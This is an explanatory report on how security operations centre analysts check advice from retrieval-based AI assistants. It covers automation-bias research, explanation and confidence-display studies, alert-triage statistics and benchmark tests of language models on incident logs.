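# Human validation of AI guidance in security operations centres

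## What a security operations centre does and how retrieval-based assistants work

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computers, accounts and networks for attacks, investigates warnings and responds to the attacks it finds. Many SOC analysts now work with AI assistants that retrieve logs and documents, then suggest what happened and what to do. Validation means that a person checks those suggestions before relying on them. A survey of 444 practitioners by the training company SANS (2026) found that 79% of SOCs use AI or machine-learning tools, a category much wider than retrieval-based assistants. According to Dataminr's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), a summary by the survey's sponsor, only 36% have built the tools into a defined workflow. Without a defined workflow, analysts largely decide for themselves how much to check.

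### From telemetry to response

Computers, accounts and networks produce telemetry, meaning records of sign-ins, running programs, network connections and changed settings. Detection software searches the telemetry with fixed rules or statistical models and raises an alert when something matches. Arctic Wolf (2025), which monitors security for about 10,000 organisations, reported 330 trillion raw observations and 8.6 million alerts, or about one alert for every 38 million observations. Other software then groups related alerts into an incident, which an analyst investigates and resolves.

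The following invented incident shows the path. At 08:41 on a Tuesday, someone signs in to the account of a finance employee in Leeds from Portugal for the first time. At 08:53, someone using the account creates a mail rule that forwards every message containing the word "invoice" to an address outside the company. Each event triggers an alert, and the monitoring software joins the two into one incident. The employee may be travelling and may have set up the rule for convenience, or a criminal may have taken over the mailbox to intercept payments.

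A first-line, or tier-1, analyst makes the first judgement about an alert, called triage. *SAIBERSOC* (2020), a paper on testing SOCs with simulated attacks, describes the usual division of work: tier-1 analysts evaluate incoming alerts, tier-1 and tier-2 analysts investigate the attacks they identify, and tiers 2 and 3 take over what tier 1 passes on. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards agency NIST, suggests that organisations consider naming a lead for each incident. It distinguishes escalation, which brings in more resources or time, from elevation, which brings in more senior management. Ending one employee's sessions is a routine step, but senior managers may reserve the decision to shut down a critical service.

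Playbooks set out the steps for common types of incident. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from the US not-for-profit research company MITRE, recommends combining them with a written charter that gives the SOC authority to act. It also advises leaving analysts some freedom to use their intuition and experience, since a playbook cannot cover every case.

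### Why most alerts are harmless

The best figures come from *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, in which Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from four years at one US supercomputing centre with a nine-person SOC. Between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts arrived each day, and only 0.01% were connected to a successful attack. At least 27% came from failed attacks. Another 49% were benign triggers, meaning the detection rule worked correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation. The centre keeps parts of its network open to outside researchers, so a company with a closed network would probably see a different mix.

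Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed 21 practitioners for *99% False Positives* and likewise found that most of what analysts call false positives are benign triggers. A better detection rule would not remove many of these alerts, because the existing rule already describes the event accurately. Recognising them as benign requires knowledge of the organisation, such as who is travelling, which old system the company has decided to tolerate, and which supplier needs access at night.

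Both alerts in the invented incident belong to this ambiguous group. SC Media's report on Arctic Wolf's data listed sign-ins from unusual locations and changes to email forwarding among the routine actions that often cause false alarms. Yet 72% of Arctic Wolf's interventions involved compromised accounts or password resets. An analyst who dismissed every such alert would usually be right but would sometimes miss a theft.

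Alerts can also miss real attacks. Of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues could compare with the alert data, there were four that the network alerts could not have revealed. An assistant that runs only when an alert arrives cannot help with those attacks.

### How retrieval-augmented generation works

A large language model writes text from patterns it learned in training. That training did not include the organisation's logs from this morning, and the model may lack information about a software flaw that researchers found after its training ended. Retrieval-augmented generation helps fill these gaps by finding relevant material and adding it to the model's input before the model writes its answer.

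Before any incident, software divides playbooks and threat reports into short passages. An embedding model converts each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. *Enhancing Security Operations Center* (2025) describes an assistant of this type for Wazuh, an open-source monitoring platform. The assistant combines live event data with three searchable collections: general incident-response knowledge, MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' techniques, and NIST's Cybersecurity Framework.

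In the invented incident, the analyst asks whether the sign-in and the forwarding rule are part of an attack. The software takes search terms from the question and the alerts, including the account name, the network address in Portugal and the outside email address.

**The search.** Logs and documents need different methods. For logs, the assistant runs a database query that selects records by account and time. Here the query returns 90 days of sign-ins, all from Britain until that morning, and a record that the new session passed the second login check. It also shows that the same session created the rule and that the rule has forwarded three messages. For documents, the software converts the question into a vector q and compares it with each passage vector p, commonly by cosine similarity:

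similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

A value near 1 means the two vectors point in almost the same direction. The search finds the company's playbook for compromised mailboxes and a threat report about criminals who forward payment messages.

**Selection.** The software ranks the results and keeps only a few passages, because a model can take in a limited amount of text and irrelevant material can mislead it. The passages it drops have no influence on the answer, even if one of them would have settled the case. The same is true of records in systems the assistant does not search, such as the employee's travel booking.

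The model receives the question, the selected material and an instruction to cite sources. It writes that the account signed in from a new country and created a forwarding rule 12 minutes later, that the threat report describes the same pattern, and that the account is probably compromised. It recommends ending the account's active sessions, disabling the rule and resetting the password, and it links to the log records and the playbook.

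*Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, by Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, describes a system that extracts technical clues from logs, looks them up in outside threat databases and appends the results to the prompt. In the paper's example, the logs contain the identifier of a flaw that became public after the model was trained. The model suggests only isolating the affected machine when it works without retrieval, but can suggest the specific fixes for that flaw when the retrieved information is added. The example does not measure how often retrieval helps.

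An agent searches several times, using the results of each search to choose the next. *SherAgent* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in the live SOC of a large internet company. The agent fills in database query templates, discards irrelevant records and picks the most promising lead to follow back towards the start of the attack. It completes an investigation in less than four minutes, whereas analysts need 10 to 20 minutes for a serious alert. A reviewer has more to check than after a single search, because one bad query early on can send all the later searches in the wrong direction.

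### Four kinds of output

The answer in the invented incident combines four kinds of statement into one piece of advice, and an analyst has to check each kind against something different.

| Output | Example | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Fact from telemetry | The account signed in from Portugal at 08:41. | The original log record, and the account and period that the query covered |
| Claim from a document | The playbook requires ending active sessions. | The passage itself, its date and the type of incident it covers |
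| Verdict | The account is probably compromised. | All the evidence, including harmless explanations and records that the assistant did not fetch |
| Recommended action | End the sessions, disable the rule and reset the password. | The playbook, the likely disruption and the analyst's authority to act |

Links to sources help most with the first two, but even an accurate quotation can mislead. Software infers the country of a sign-in from its network address, so an employee in Leeds whose traffic passes through a server in Lisbon would produce the same record. No single source can confirm the verdict, which depends on how the facts fit together and on what is absent. The verdict is also the easiest part to accept without checking, because the assistant supplies it ready-made and people tend to defer to machine output (automation bias).

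Albanese, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming for Adaptive and Agile Cyber Security Operation Centers*, compare the assistant to an apprentice whose suggestions an analyst evaluates and whose evidence the analyst can verify. They point out that analysts weigh business needs, the nature of the users and legal requirements, factors that ordinary security tools rarely capture. They propose how analysts should work, which leaves open whether analysts do work that way, particularly when the queue is long.

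### Advising and acting

An assistant that only advises needs permission to read data, while one that acts also needs permission to change systems, for example by disabling an account or disconnecting a computer. If an advisory assistant wrongly labels the finance employee's account as compromised, an analyst can still phone the employee before doing anything. An assistant with permission to act could make the same mistake and lock the employee out on the morning of a payment deadline.

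Several arrangements fall between the two. Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows* reports a survey of 534 security and IT leaders by Strike48, a security startup. In 47% of teams, people carry out the actions or approve them beforehand. Another 23% let agents act within set limits, and 30% allow high or full autonomy. The 47% combines two different jobs, because a person who carries out an action has to handle its details, while a person who approves it may only need to click once.

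Automatic responses to alerts are older than language models. From 2020, the supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied had a system that handled some alerts by itself, for instance by blocking the network address involved.

### Measuring accuracy and speed

Suppose that a SOC receives 1,000 alerts in a day, of which 10 are malicious. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI in security work, puts the median organisation at roughly 100 alerts a day and the largest near 1,000, though other counts are far higher. An assistant sorts the alerts as follows.

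| | Flagged as malicious | Judged harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 40 | 950 | 990 |
| Total | 48 | 952 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of all alerts that are malicious, is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Recall, the share of malicious alerts that the assistant flags, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Precision, the share of flagged alerts that are malicious, is 8 out of 48, or about 17%. The assistant classifies 95.8% of the alerts correctly, but a program that labelled every alert harmless would be correct for 99% of them while missing all 10 malicious ones.

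*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) adds a measure, the share of dismissed alerts that are benign. Here it is 950 out of 952, or 99.8%, even though the assistant has missed a fifth of the attacks. When attacks are rare, almost any way of dismissing alerts scores well on this measure.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate. With recall r, base rate b and a share f of harmless alerts wrongly flagged,

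precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

If r and f stay the same but only 0.01% of alerts are malicious, as at the supercomputing centre, precision falls from 17% to about 0.2%. An analyst would then open about 500 flagged alerts to find one that belonged to an attack. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, calls this a basic statistical obstacle to triage. Counting failed attacks as malicious raises the base rate at the same centre from 0.01% to at least 27%, so precision figures from studies that define "malicious" differently are not comparable.

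Mean time to resolution (MTTR) is the average time from opening an incident to marking it resolved. Suppose each of the 48 flagged alerts becomes an incident, and analysts spend 15 minutes on each harmless one and 120 minutes on each attack. The MTTR is then 32.5 minutes. If an assistant cuts the time for harmless cases to 5 minutes, the MTTR falls to about 24 minutes, although each attack still takes 120 minutes. If analysts also wrongly close two of the attacks as harmless after 5 minutes, the MTTR falls to about 19 minutes. The two other attacks, which the assistant never flagged, are left out of the average.

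Studies also measure time from different starting points. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, a Microsoft study (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024), measures from the moment an analyst first opens an incident, which excludes any time the incident spent in the queue.

"Shorter response" can therefore mean at least three things. Faster triage means an earlier first judgement. Faster containment means less time before the attacker loses the ability to do more harm, which in the invented incident happens when someone ends the sessions and disables the rule. Faster closure means finishing the whole case earlier, including finding out what the three forwarded messages contained and warning any affected suppliers. The gaps between these can be large. In the 2017 WannaCry attack on Britain's health service, containment took about 8 hours, patching about 5 days and full restoration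 about a week, according to the timeline that Hammar and colleagues use. For a stolen mailbox, containment usually matters most, and average closure time is a poor measure of it.

### Retrieval as one part of a product

Most studies test whole products that retrieve data and generate text, and rarely isolate the effect of retrieval. Microsoft's Security Copilot, which Bono and colleagues studied, retrieves threat intelligence, but it also summarises incidents, explains malicious scripts, writes log queries and guides analysts towards a response. If analysts work faster with it, any of these features could be the reason.

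To isolate the effect of retrieval, researchers would have to give analysts the same assistant with search switched on and off. Hammar and colleagues made a similar comparison without analysts, removing parts of their system one at a time and testing it on logs from past incidents. Retrieval improved performance, but by less than either additional training on incident data or a planning step that compares several possible actions before choosing one.

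## Why people accept wrong machine advice and what makes them check it

Even an assistant with good retrieval will sometimes give wrong advice, and how much harm this does depends on whether the analyst notices. Psychologists began to study this problem in the 1990s, mainly in aviation, where pilots were leaving more of their monitoring to computers. They used the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it.

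### Errors of omission and commission

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. An error of omission happens when people miss a problem because the machine did not point it out. An error of commission happens when they follow wrong machine advice without checking it or despite contradictory information. In the invented Leeds incident, an analyst would make an error of omission by overlooking the forwarding rule because the assistant's summary mentioned only the sign-in. Locking the account without checking the assistant's advice would be an error of commission if the employee was in Lisbon on business and had set up the rule.

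Skitka had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft, steering after a moving target while watching a map and gauges. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. In another six events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average.

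Yet the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89% of events, compared with 84% for students without it. An aid can therefore improve average accuracy while causing people to miss events they would have caught alone. In a SOC, where attacks are rare, these misses could be the cases that matter most.

The students thought that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so blind faith does not explain these results. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors, although a correlation among 39 people cannot show whether the feeling or the errors came first.

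In a second experiment, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students. Some students flew alone and others flew with a partner who helped to monitor. Half saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. In training, some learned that they could check the aid, some that they must, and some also learned about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. Neither the partner nor the "Verify" label made a difference. Students who had learned about the errors followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.31 for those who had learned only that they must check and 3.84 for those who had learned only that they could. None of these remedies reduced errors of omission.

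This is a problem for SOCs, where the obvious safeguards are a reminder to check AI output and a second reviewer. However, the second person in Skitka's pairs was also busy with multiplication problems, so a reviewer with time to investigate might do better.

Skitka considered two explanations for errors of commission. People may stop looking once the machine has given an answer, or they may see the contrary evidence and discount it. Showing the relevant log record next to the verdict should help people who stop looking, but it would be less helpful to people who trust the machine over the record.

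Professional pilots make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried to make some pilots feel accountable for their performance in simulated flights, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, though careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. The pilots also tended to "remember" confirming signals that had never appeared. An analyst's account of what they checked may therefore be less reliable than a record of which logs they opened.

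### Workload, trust and the opposite mistake

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley reviewed the research and distinguished misuse, which is relying on automation too much, from disuse, which is neglecting automation that would have helped. Workload and a machine's reliability affect how well people monitor the machine. A busy person has less attention to give it, and someone who has checked a reliable machine 50 times without finding a mistake has little reason to expect one the next time. Parasuraman and Riley also found that individuals differ widely, which makes it hard to predict how any one person will use a machine.

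*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of people trusting machines too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Lee and See argue that trust should be calibrated, meaning that it should match what the machine can do.

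SOCs also have good reason to worry about disuse. An analyst who has to open hundreds of flagged alerts to find one attack may start to ignore the flags, including the right one. First impressions matter too. Earlier research reviewed in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people rely on a system more when they see its strengths before its weaknesses. Some people turn against an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it makes fewer mistakes than humans do. Analysts could therefore rely more on an assistant introduced with a few impressive demonstrations, and turn against one that fails in its first week.

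The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts, concludes that automation bias persists with newer AI tools. It identifies a preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of the bias, whose size and persistence seem to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Proposed remedies include giving users accurate expectations of the system and running "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its staff rely on AI too much. The report adds that people often delegate work to AI for convenience, so remedies that make them do the work again take away part of the benefit.

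Beck and colleagues supply some of the best recent evidence on effort. They asked 2,784 people in the United States to review carbon dioxide figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers controlled the suggestions themselves and varied three things at random:

- whether the first three of the ten suggestions were all right or all wrong
- whether a participant who flagged an error also had to correct it
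- whether accurate work earned a bonus

Participants who had to make the corrections were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. The bonus had no consistent effect. Attitudes to AI, measured a week earlier, predicted performance better than anything else, and sceptical participants caught errors more reliably.

Many SOC tools may create the same problem by accident. If an analyst can accept the verdict "harmless" with one click but has to write a paragraph to overrule it, agreeing is the easier choice at the end of a long shift. Requiring the same short justification for either decision would remove that difference, but it would also slow analysts down in the many cases where the assistant is right.

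### When a check is worth its cost

A simple inequality shows how these influences fit together. It is an illustration, with invented numbers, and not a measured law. A check pays when

p × c × L > k

where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, c is the chance that the check catches the error, L is the loss avoided by catching it, and k is the cost of the check.

The assistant in the earlier example judged 952 of a day's 1,000 alerts harmless and was wrong about two of them, so p is about 0.2%. If a missed attack costs £20,000, and a ten-minute check costs £10 and catches 60% of errors, each check is worth about £25 on average, well above its cost. But checking all 952 alerts would take about 159 hours of work every day. When analysts are scarce, each check also delays work on other alerts, so a SOC has to choose which verdicts to check.

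The value of c depends on the kind of check. If the assistant failed to fetch a relevant log record, rereading its summary will almost never reveal the error, whereas running a separate query might reveal it at once. The value also depends on the analyst's skill, which can decline. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it. Their review gives no comparable figure for analysts, but an analyst who rarely investigates without the assistant could lose skill in the same way.

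Checking also takes ten minutes of the analyst's time and puts them behind in the queue, while the employer would bear most of the £20,000 loss. Skipping the check can therefore make sense for the analyst even when it is a bad decision for the organisation.

Checking also determines whether an assistant saves time at all. As another illustration, let m be the time an investigation takes by hand, t the time needed to check the assistant's draft, and b the share of drafts so bad that the analyst has to start again. Assistance saves time only when

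t + b × m < m

If a task takes 30 minutes by hand, checking the assistant's draft takes 8 minutes, and 20% of drafts are bad and must be redone by hand, the average is 8 + 0.2 × 30 = 14 minutes, less than half the manual time. If the check takes 25 minutes, the average is 31 minutes, and the analyst would be faster without the assistant. The assistant saves time only if the check takes less than 24 minutes.

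This calculation holds only if the analyst catches every bad draft. If the analyst catches only half of them in the 8-minute check, the average falls from 14 minutes to 11 because the analyst redoes fewer cases, but one case in ten ends with a bad answer. Careless checking then looks like higher productivity, just as wrongly closed attacks lowered the MTTR.

### Deciding first, explanations and source links

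Having people think before they see the advice can help them notice errors. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people who had to replace an ingredient in pictured meals to cut carbohydrates. One design required participants to decide before the AI's suggestion appeared and then let them change their minds. Another made them wait for the suggestion, and a third showed it only on request. Taken together, the three designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and people who enjoy demanding thought benefited more than others.

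In a SOC, deciding first would mean the analyst reads the raw alert and records a provisional verdict before opening the assistant's answer. This protects against anchoring, in which a first suggestion biases later judgements towards it. It also takes up some of the time the assistant is meant to save, so it makes more sense for a suspected mailbox theft than for every alert in the queue. The experiment predates today's language models, and its task, choosing ingredients, is very different from investigating an attack.

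Explanations seem to help when they make an error easier to find. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check against it. The benefit shrank when the explanation was hard to follow. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced overreliance, in contrast to Beck and colleagues' result. The two studies used different tasks and reward sizes, so it is unclear whether a bonus would make analysts more careful.

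An explanation of why an account "shows signs of compromise" can't be checked the way a maze route can, by tracing it to see whether it reaches the exit. It may even make people more likely to accept wrong advice. In an experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

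That result is a reason to give analysts links to log records and playbook passages rather than longer explanations. It does not show how analysts would use the links, because checking a factual answer against a web page is easier than deciding what an unusual sign-in means.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) go further in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, arguing that the field should put verification ahead of explanations produced after the fact. Such explanations often come from a second, simpler model that only approximates the first, so an analyst could be convinced by one that misdescribes how the system reached its verdict. The researchers want qualified experts to test outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes. Testing against outcomes is difficult in a SOC because they may stay unknown for weeks, particularly after an analyst has closed an alert as harmless and nobody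 looks at it again.

### An experiment on explanation styles in alert triage

Security researchers have mostly asked for better explanations. *Survey Perspective* (2025), a paper on threat intelligence, describes analysts who receive conflicting results from different tools and presents explainable AI as a way to improve trust and efficiency.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four styles of explanation. Rajhans, a software engineering manager at the security company Palo Alto Networks, recruited 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Each person classified 16 simulated alerts, four with each style, as real threats, benign anomalies or false positives. Two senior analysts had agreed on the correct answers beforehand.

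The confidence display showed the AI's estimated probability as a bar. The written rationale was two or three sentences leading from an observation to a conclusion. The counterfactual described what would have changed the verdict. For instance, the alert would have had a lower priority if the network address had not been on a list of known threats. The hybrid showed the confidence bar first and let participants open a written rationale underneath.

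| | Confidence display | Written rationale | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct classifications | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Average time per alert | 18.4 s | 16.7 s | 21.2 s | 19.1 s |
| Reported workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust score (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Changed their first judgement | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

The hybrid and counterfactual styles both did better than the other two, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. The counterfactual took the most time and effort. Participants read the written rationales quickly, and novices sometimes accepted them uncritically, much as Kim and colleagues' results would suggest. Adding the rationale to a confidence bar took less than a second more per alert and raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, which would be a large gain for so little time if it held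 up in practice.

There are several reasons to doubt that it would. The 24 participants judged four alerts each, so every percentage in the table is based on 96 judgements, half of them from students. Participants spent about 20 seconds on an alert, whereas the analysts Li and colleagues describe need at least 10 minutes for a serious one. Rajhans also calls the sample small and the resulting design advice preliminary.

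A larger problem is that nobody in the experiment classified alerts without AI, so it can rank the four styles but cannot show that any of them is better than having the analyst work without AI. Rajhans also does not report how often the AI's recommendations were right. If they were right 90% of the time, even the best group would have done better by accepting every recommendation.

The measure of trust has a similar weakness. Rajhans calls it trust calibration but took it from a questionnaire about trust in automation, which measures how much people trust the system, not whether they trust it at the right moments. If the AI doesn't deserve the extra trust, a rise from 54 to 78 is a bad result. Measuring calibration requires comparing how often people accept the advice when it is right with how often they accept it when it is wrong. That takes seeded errors, which are wrong answers put in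 on purpose, as in a phishing trial. The count of changed judgements is similarly ambiguous, because it includes any change made after reading the explanation, even one from right to wrong.

### Confidence scores when a miss costs more than a false alarm

Even an accurate confidence score can mislead an analyst who misreads it. If an assistant labels an alert harmless with 85% confidence, the analyst may be reassured and overlook the 15% chance of an attack.

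Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, work out when such a chance is too high. Let a missed attack cost 10 units and a false alarm 1 unit, and let p now stand for the probability that an alert is malicious. Closing the alert has an expected cost of 10p, and escalating it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Escalation is cheaper when 10p is greater than 1 − p, which gives the threshold

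p = 1 / (1 + 10) ≈ 9%

The alert with a 15% chance of being an attack is therefore worth escalating. An analyst who closes every alert below 50% treats a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad.

Chowdhury and Tanvir applied three rules to a public dataset of network traffic, using two standard detection models. With one of the models, logistic regression, a 50% threshold missed 23,693 attacks and raised 12,959 false alarms. A 70% threshold, meant to imitate an analyst who acts only on high confidence, missed 32,490 attacks. Their proposed rule used the 9% threshold on scores calibrated so that, for example, about 20% of alerts scored at 20% would be malicious. It missed only 2,286 attacks but raised 20,396 false alarms.

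The "analysts" in Chowdhury and Tanvir's results are fixed thresholds, not people, because they left their planned 40-person study for future work. Most of the improvement follows from arithmetic, because a lower threshold always catches at least as many attacks, and they scored the rules with the same 10-to-1 cost ratio they had used to choose the threshold. They also added a safety rule that escalates alerts between 45% and 55% as uncertain, but the 9% threshold already escalates all of these.

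The threshold is still useful if the scores are calibrated to the SOC that uses them. Attacks are common in the test data but very rare in most live queues, so a model calibrated on the test data would overestimate the danger in those queues. The cost ratio also needs thought, because the harm from each kind of error depends on the system. A missed attack on a finance mailbox may do far more harm than ten false alarms, but a false alarm that shuts down a hospital system also does considerable harm.

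### An explanation tool in a live SOC

*Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of adding explanations to a working system. Eleven analysts at a large company already used a model that classified files as malicious, benign or uncertain. The new tool listed the features that had most influenced each verdict, with red bars for those that pointed towards malware and green bars for those that pointed away. The researchers recorded clicks and case histories for 36 days before the change and 43 days after it.

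The model raised 2,834 alerts in that time, and the study covers the 17 that analysts promoted to events for deeper investigation. Analysts had opened the old explanations in two of nine events, and they opened the new ones in two of eight. They agreed with the model in 15 of the 16 events where it gave a definite verdict. Only one analyst answered the questionnaire about trust.

Nyre-Yu and colleagues concluded that analysts made little use of the tool and that it did not improve the accuracy of their decisions. The first conclusion is fairly convincing. The second is much weaker, because analysts opened explanations for only two events before the change and two after it, too few to show an improvement even if there had been one. The study also leaves out the alerts that analysts closed, where any missed attacks would be.

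Analysts made little use of the explanations, partly because the explanations sat in a collapsible menu in a separate program, away from the screen where analysts recorded their decisions. A single day of training did not overcome this. More importantly, analysts could reach a verdict faster by other means, such as looking at the suspicious file itself, than by working out why one of several detection tools had raised an alarm. In terms of the first inequality, opening the explanation made a check more work without making it much more likely to catch an error.

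Other studies of analysts fit this account. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) cites two in its review of the research. In work by Rastogi and colleagues, generic explanations often failed to meet analysts' needs under time pressure. In work by Mink and colleagues, analysts preferred explanations with context that helped them verify a result. For a suspicious sign-in, such an explanation would show the account's previous sign-ins and the employee's travel plans first, with the model's most influential features listed below.

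Nyre-Yu and colleagues found that the people who wanted to know how the model worked were the specialists who maintained it. These specialists had to find its wrong predictions and decide which files to add to its training data. The missing feature they most wanted was a measure of how certain the model was.

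## Technical tests of retrieval: what it fixes and what it gets wrong

Links to log records help an analyst only if the assistant has fetched the right records and read them correctly. Researchers can test this without analysts by giving an assistant the logs of a known attack and comparing its answers with the known answers. Retrieval usually improves the assistant's answers in these tests, but how much depends heavily on the queries, instructions and checks that programmers build around the model.

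### Finding an attack in the logs

*Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (Cadet, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on the logs of 17 malware infections, about 95,000 events in all. The models had to answer 129 questions, such as which computer the malware had infected, who was using it and which outside servers it had contacted. The reference answers came mainly from experts' published solutions to training exercises and contests.

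Fixed database queries first reduce the events to summaries, such as the most frequent alerts or the accounts that signed in from each address. An embedding search then selects the seven summaries closest to the question and passes them to the model. In a case named Fake Authenticator, network alerts showed that one internal address was in contact with a malicious server, but not whose computer it was. Sign-in records linked the address to a username and a machine, and web records showed that the machine had downloaded a script from the same server. The model could connect the three summaries because they shared an address.

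The table gives each model's recall, which here means the share of the reference answers it found. The last two columns cover the malware cases.

| Model | Malware cases | Active Directory attack | Time per case | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94% | 96% | 100 s | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 89% | 96% | 110 s | $0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81% | 81% | 200 s | own hardware |
| Cisco Foundation-Sec-8B | 71% | 81% | 376 s | own hardware |
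| GPT-4o | 69% | 69% | 19 s | $0.09 |
| GPT-5.2 | 68% | 58% | 17 s | $0.09 |
| GPT-4 | 67% | 62% | 18 s | $0.11 |
| GPT-5-mini | 64% | 46% | 18 s | $0.01 |

DeepSeek came within five points of Claude at one-fifteenth of the cost. At 1,000 cases a day, the bill would be about $240 a month instead of $3,600. That saves 11 cents a case, the cost of about five seconds of an analyst's time at the earlier rate of £10 for ten minutes, so the saving disappears if the cheaper model's extra misses cause any additional work. Llama and the Cisco model run on an organisation's own computers, which matters where logs may not leave the building. Despite its specialised security training, the Cisco model did not outperform Llama, a much larger general model.

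The models differed most in how well they combined evidence. With only one summary, the GPT models found about 46% of the answers and Claude 39%, because Claude tended to reply that the data did not contain the answer. With seven summaries, Claude was far ahead. Using 14 did not improve Claude's score further and slightly lowered the scores of most other models.

Cadet and colleagues also tested the Fake Authenticator case without retrieval, filling each model's input with as many raw logs as would fit. Claude received the first 158 of the 3,694 events and the GPT models the first 22. These early events mostly recorded a computer starting up. Recall fell from 100% to 50% for Claude and DeepSeek, and from 56–69% to 38% for the GPT models. All the models still identified the victim's computer, but they missed all of the attack infrastructure (the malicious domains, servers and certificates).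 This shows that a model needs some way of selecting logs, but it is weaker evidence for the paper's retrieval method in particular, because an agent that wrote its own queries would not be limited to the earliest events.

The second test used an exercise in which one team attacked a Windows network and another defended it. The attackers abused Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and computers. They obtained a certificate that let an ordinary user pose as the administrator, then used it to reach the server that controls the network. The models had to list the steps the attackers took in three successive periods of about five minutes each. Claude and DeepSeek found 25 of the 26 steps, and GPT-5-mini found 12. No model reported a step that had not happened.

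Claude also recommended defensive actions. On average over the three windows, these covered 89% of what the defenders did, and 76% of the recommendations matched the defenders' actions, with some allowance for equivalent measures. The embedding search had nothing to select in this test, because nine database queries produced nine summaries and each model received all of them. The results therefore reflect the queries and the models' ability to connect the query results.

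Both tests probably make the system look better than it is. The researchers developed the queries for these types of attack and checked them against known attack data, so a different type would need new queries. The malware questions also assume that an infection has occurred, but an analyst with a queue of mostly harmless alerts first has to decide whether there was an attack.

### Choosing a response

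Hammar and colleagues tested retrieval as part of a system that plans what to do after an attack. They first trained a small open model on 68,000 examples of incidents and suitable responses. About 500 of these came from attacks on their own test network, and larger commercial models wrote the rest.

During an incident, retrieval supplements the logs with outside threat information. The flaw in the earlier example is CVE-2021-44228, better known as Log4Shell. The example assumes a model whose training data ended in 2020, and that model could suggest specific fixes only with retrieval.

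The final step tries to filter out bad advice. The model proposes three actions, simulates three possible continuations of each and chooses the action with the shortest average path to recovery. Hammar and colleagues call an action hallucinated if it brings recovery no closer. If each suggestion independently has a probability h of being hallucinated, the probability that all N suggestions are is

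h^N

With h at 50% and three suggestions, this is 12.5%. The system must also recognise the useful suggestion, and the same model that proposes the actions predicts their effects. Hammar and colleagues prove that the choice will be sound if enough simulations run, at least one suggestion is useful, and

δ > 2η × J × (K + 1)

where δ is the smallest saving from a useful action, η is the error in the model's predictions on a scale from 0 to 2, and J and K are the longest true and predicted recovery times. If both recovery times are 13 actions and a useful action saves one, η has to be below about 0.003. The model would have to predict the effects of its advice almost perfectly, so the proof offers little assurance in practice.

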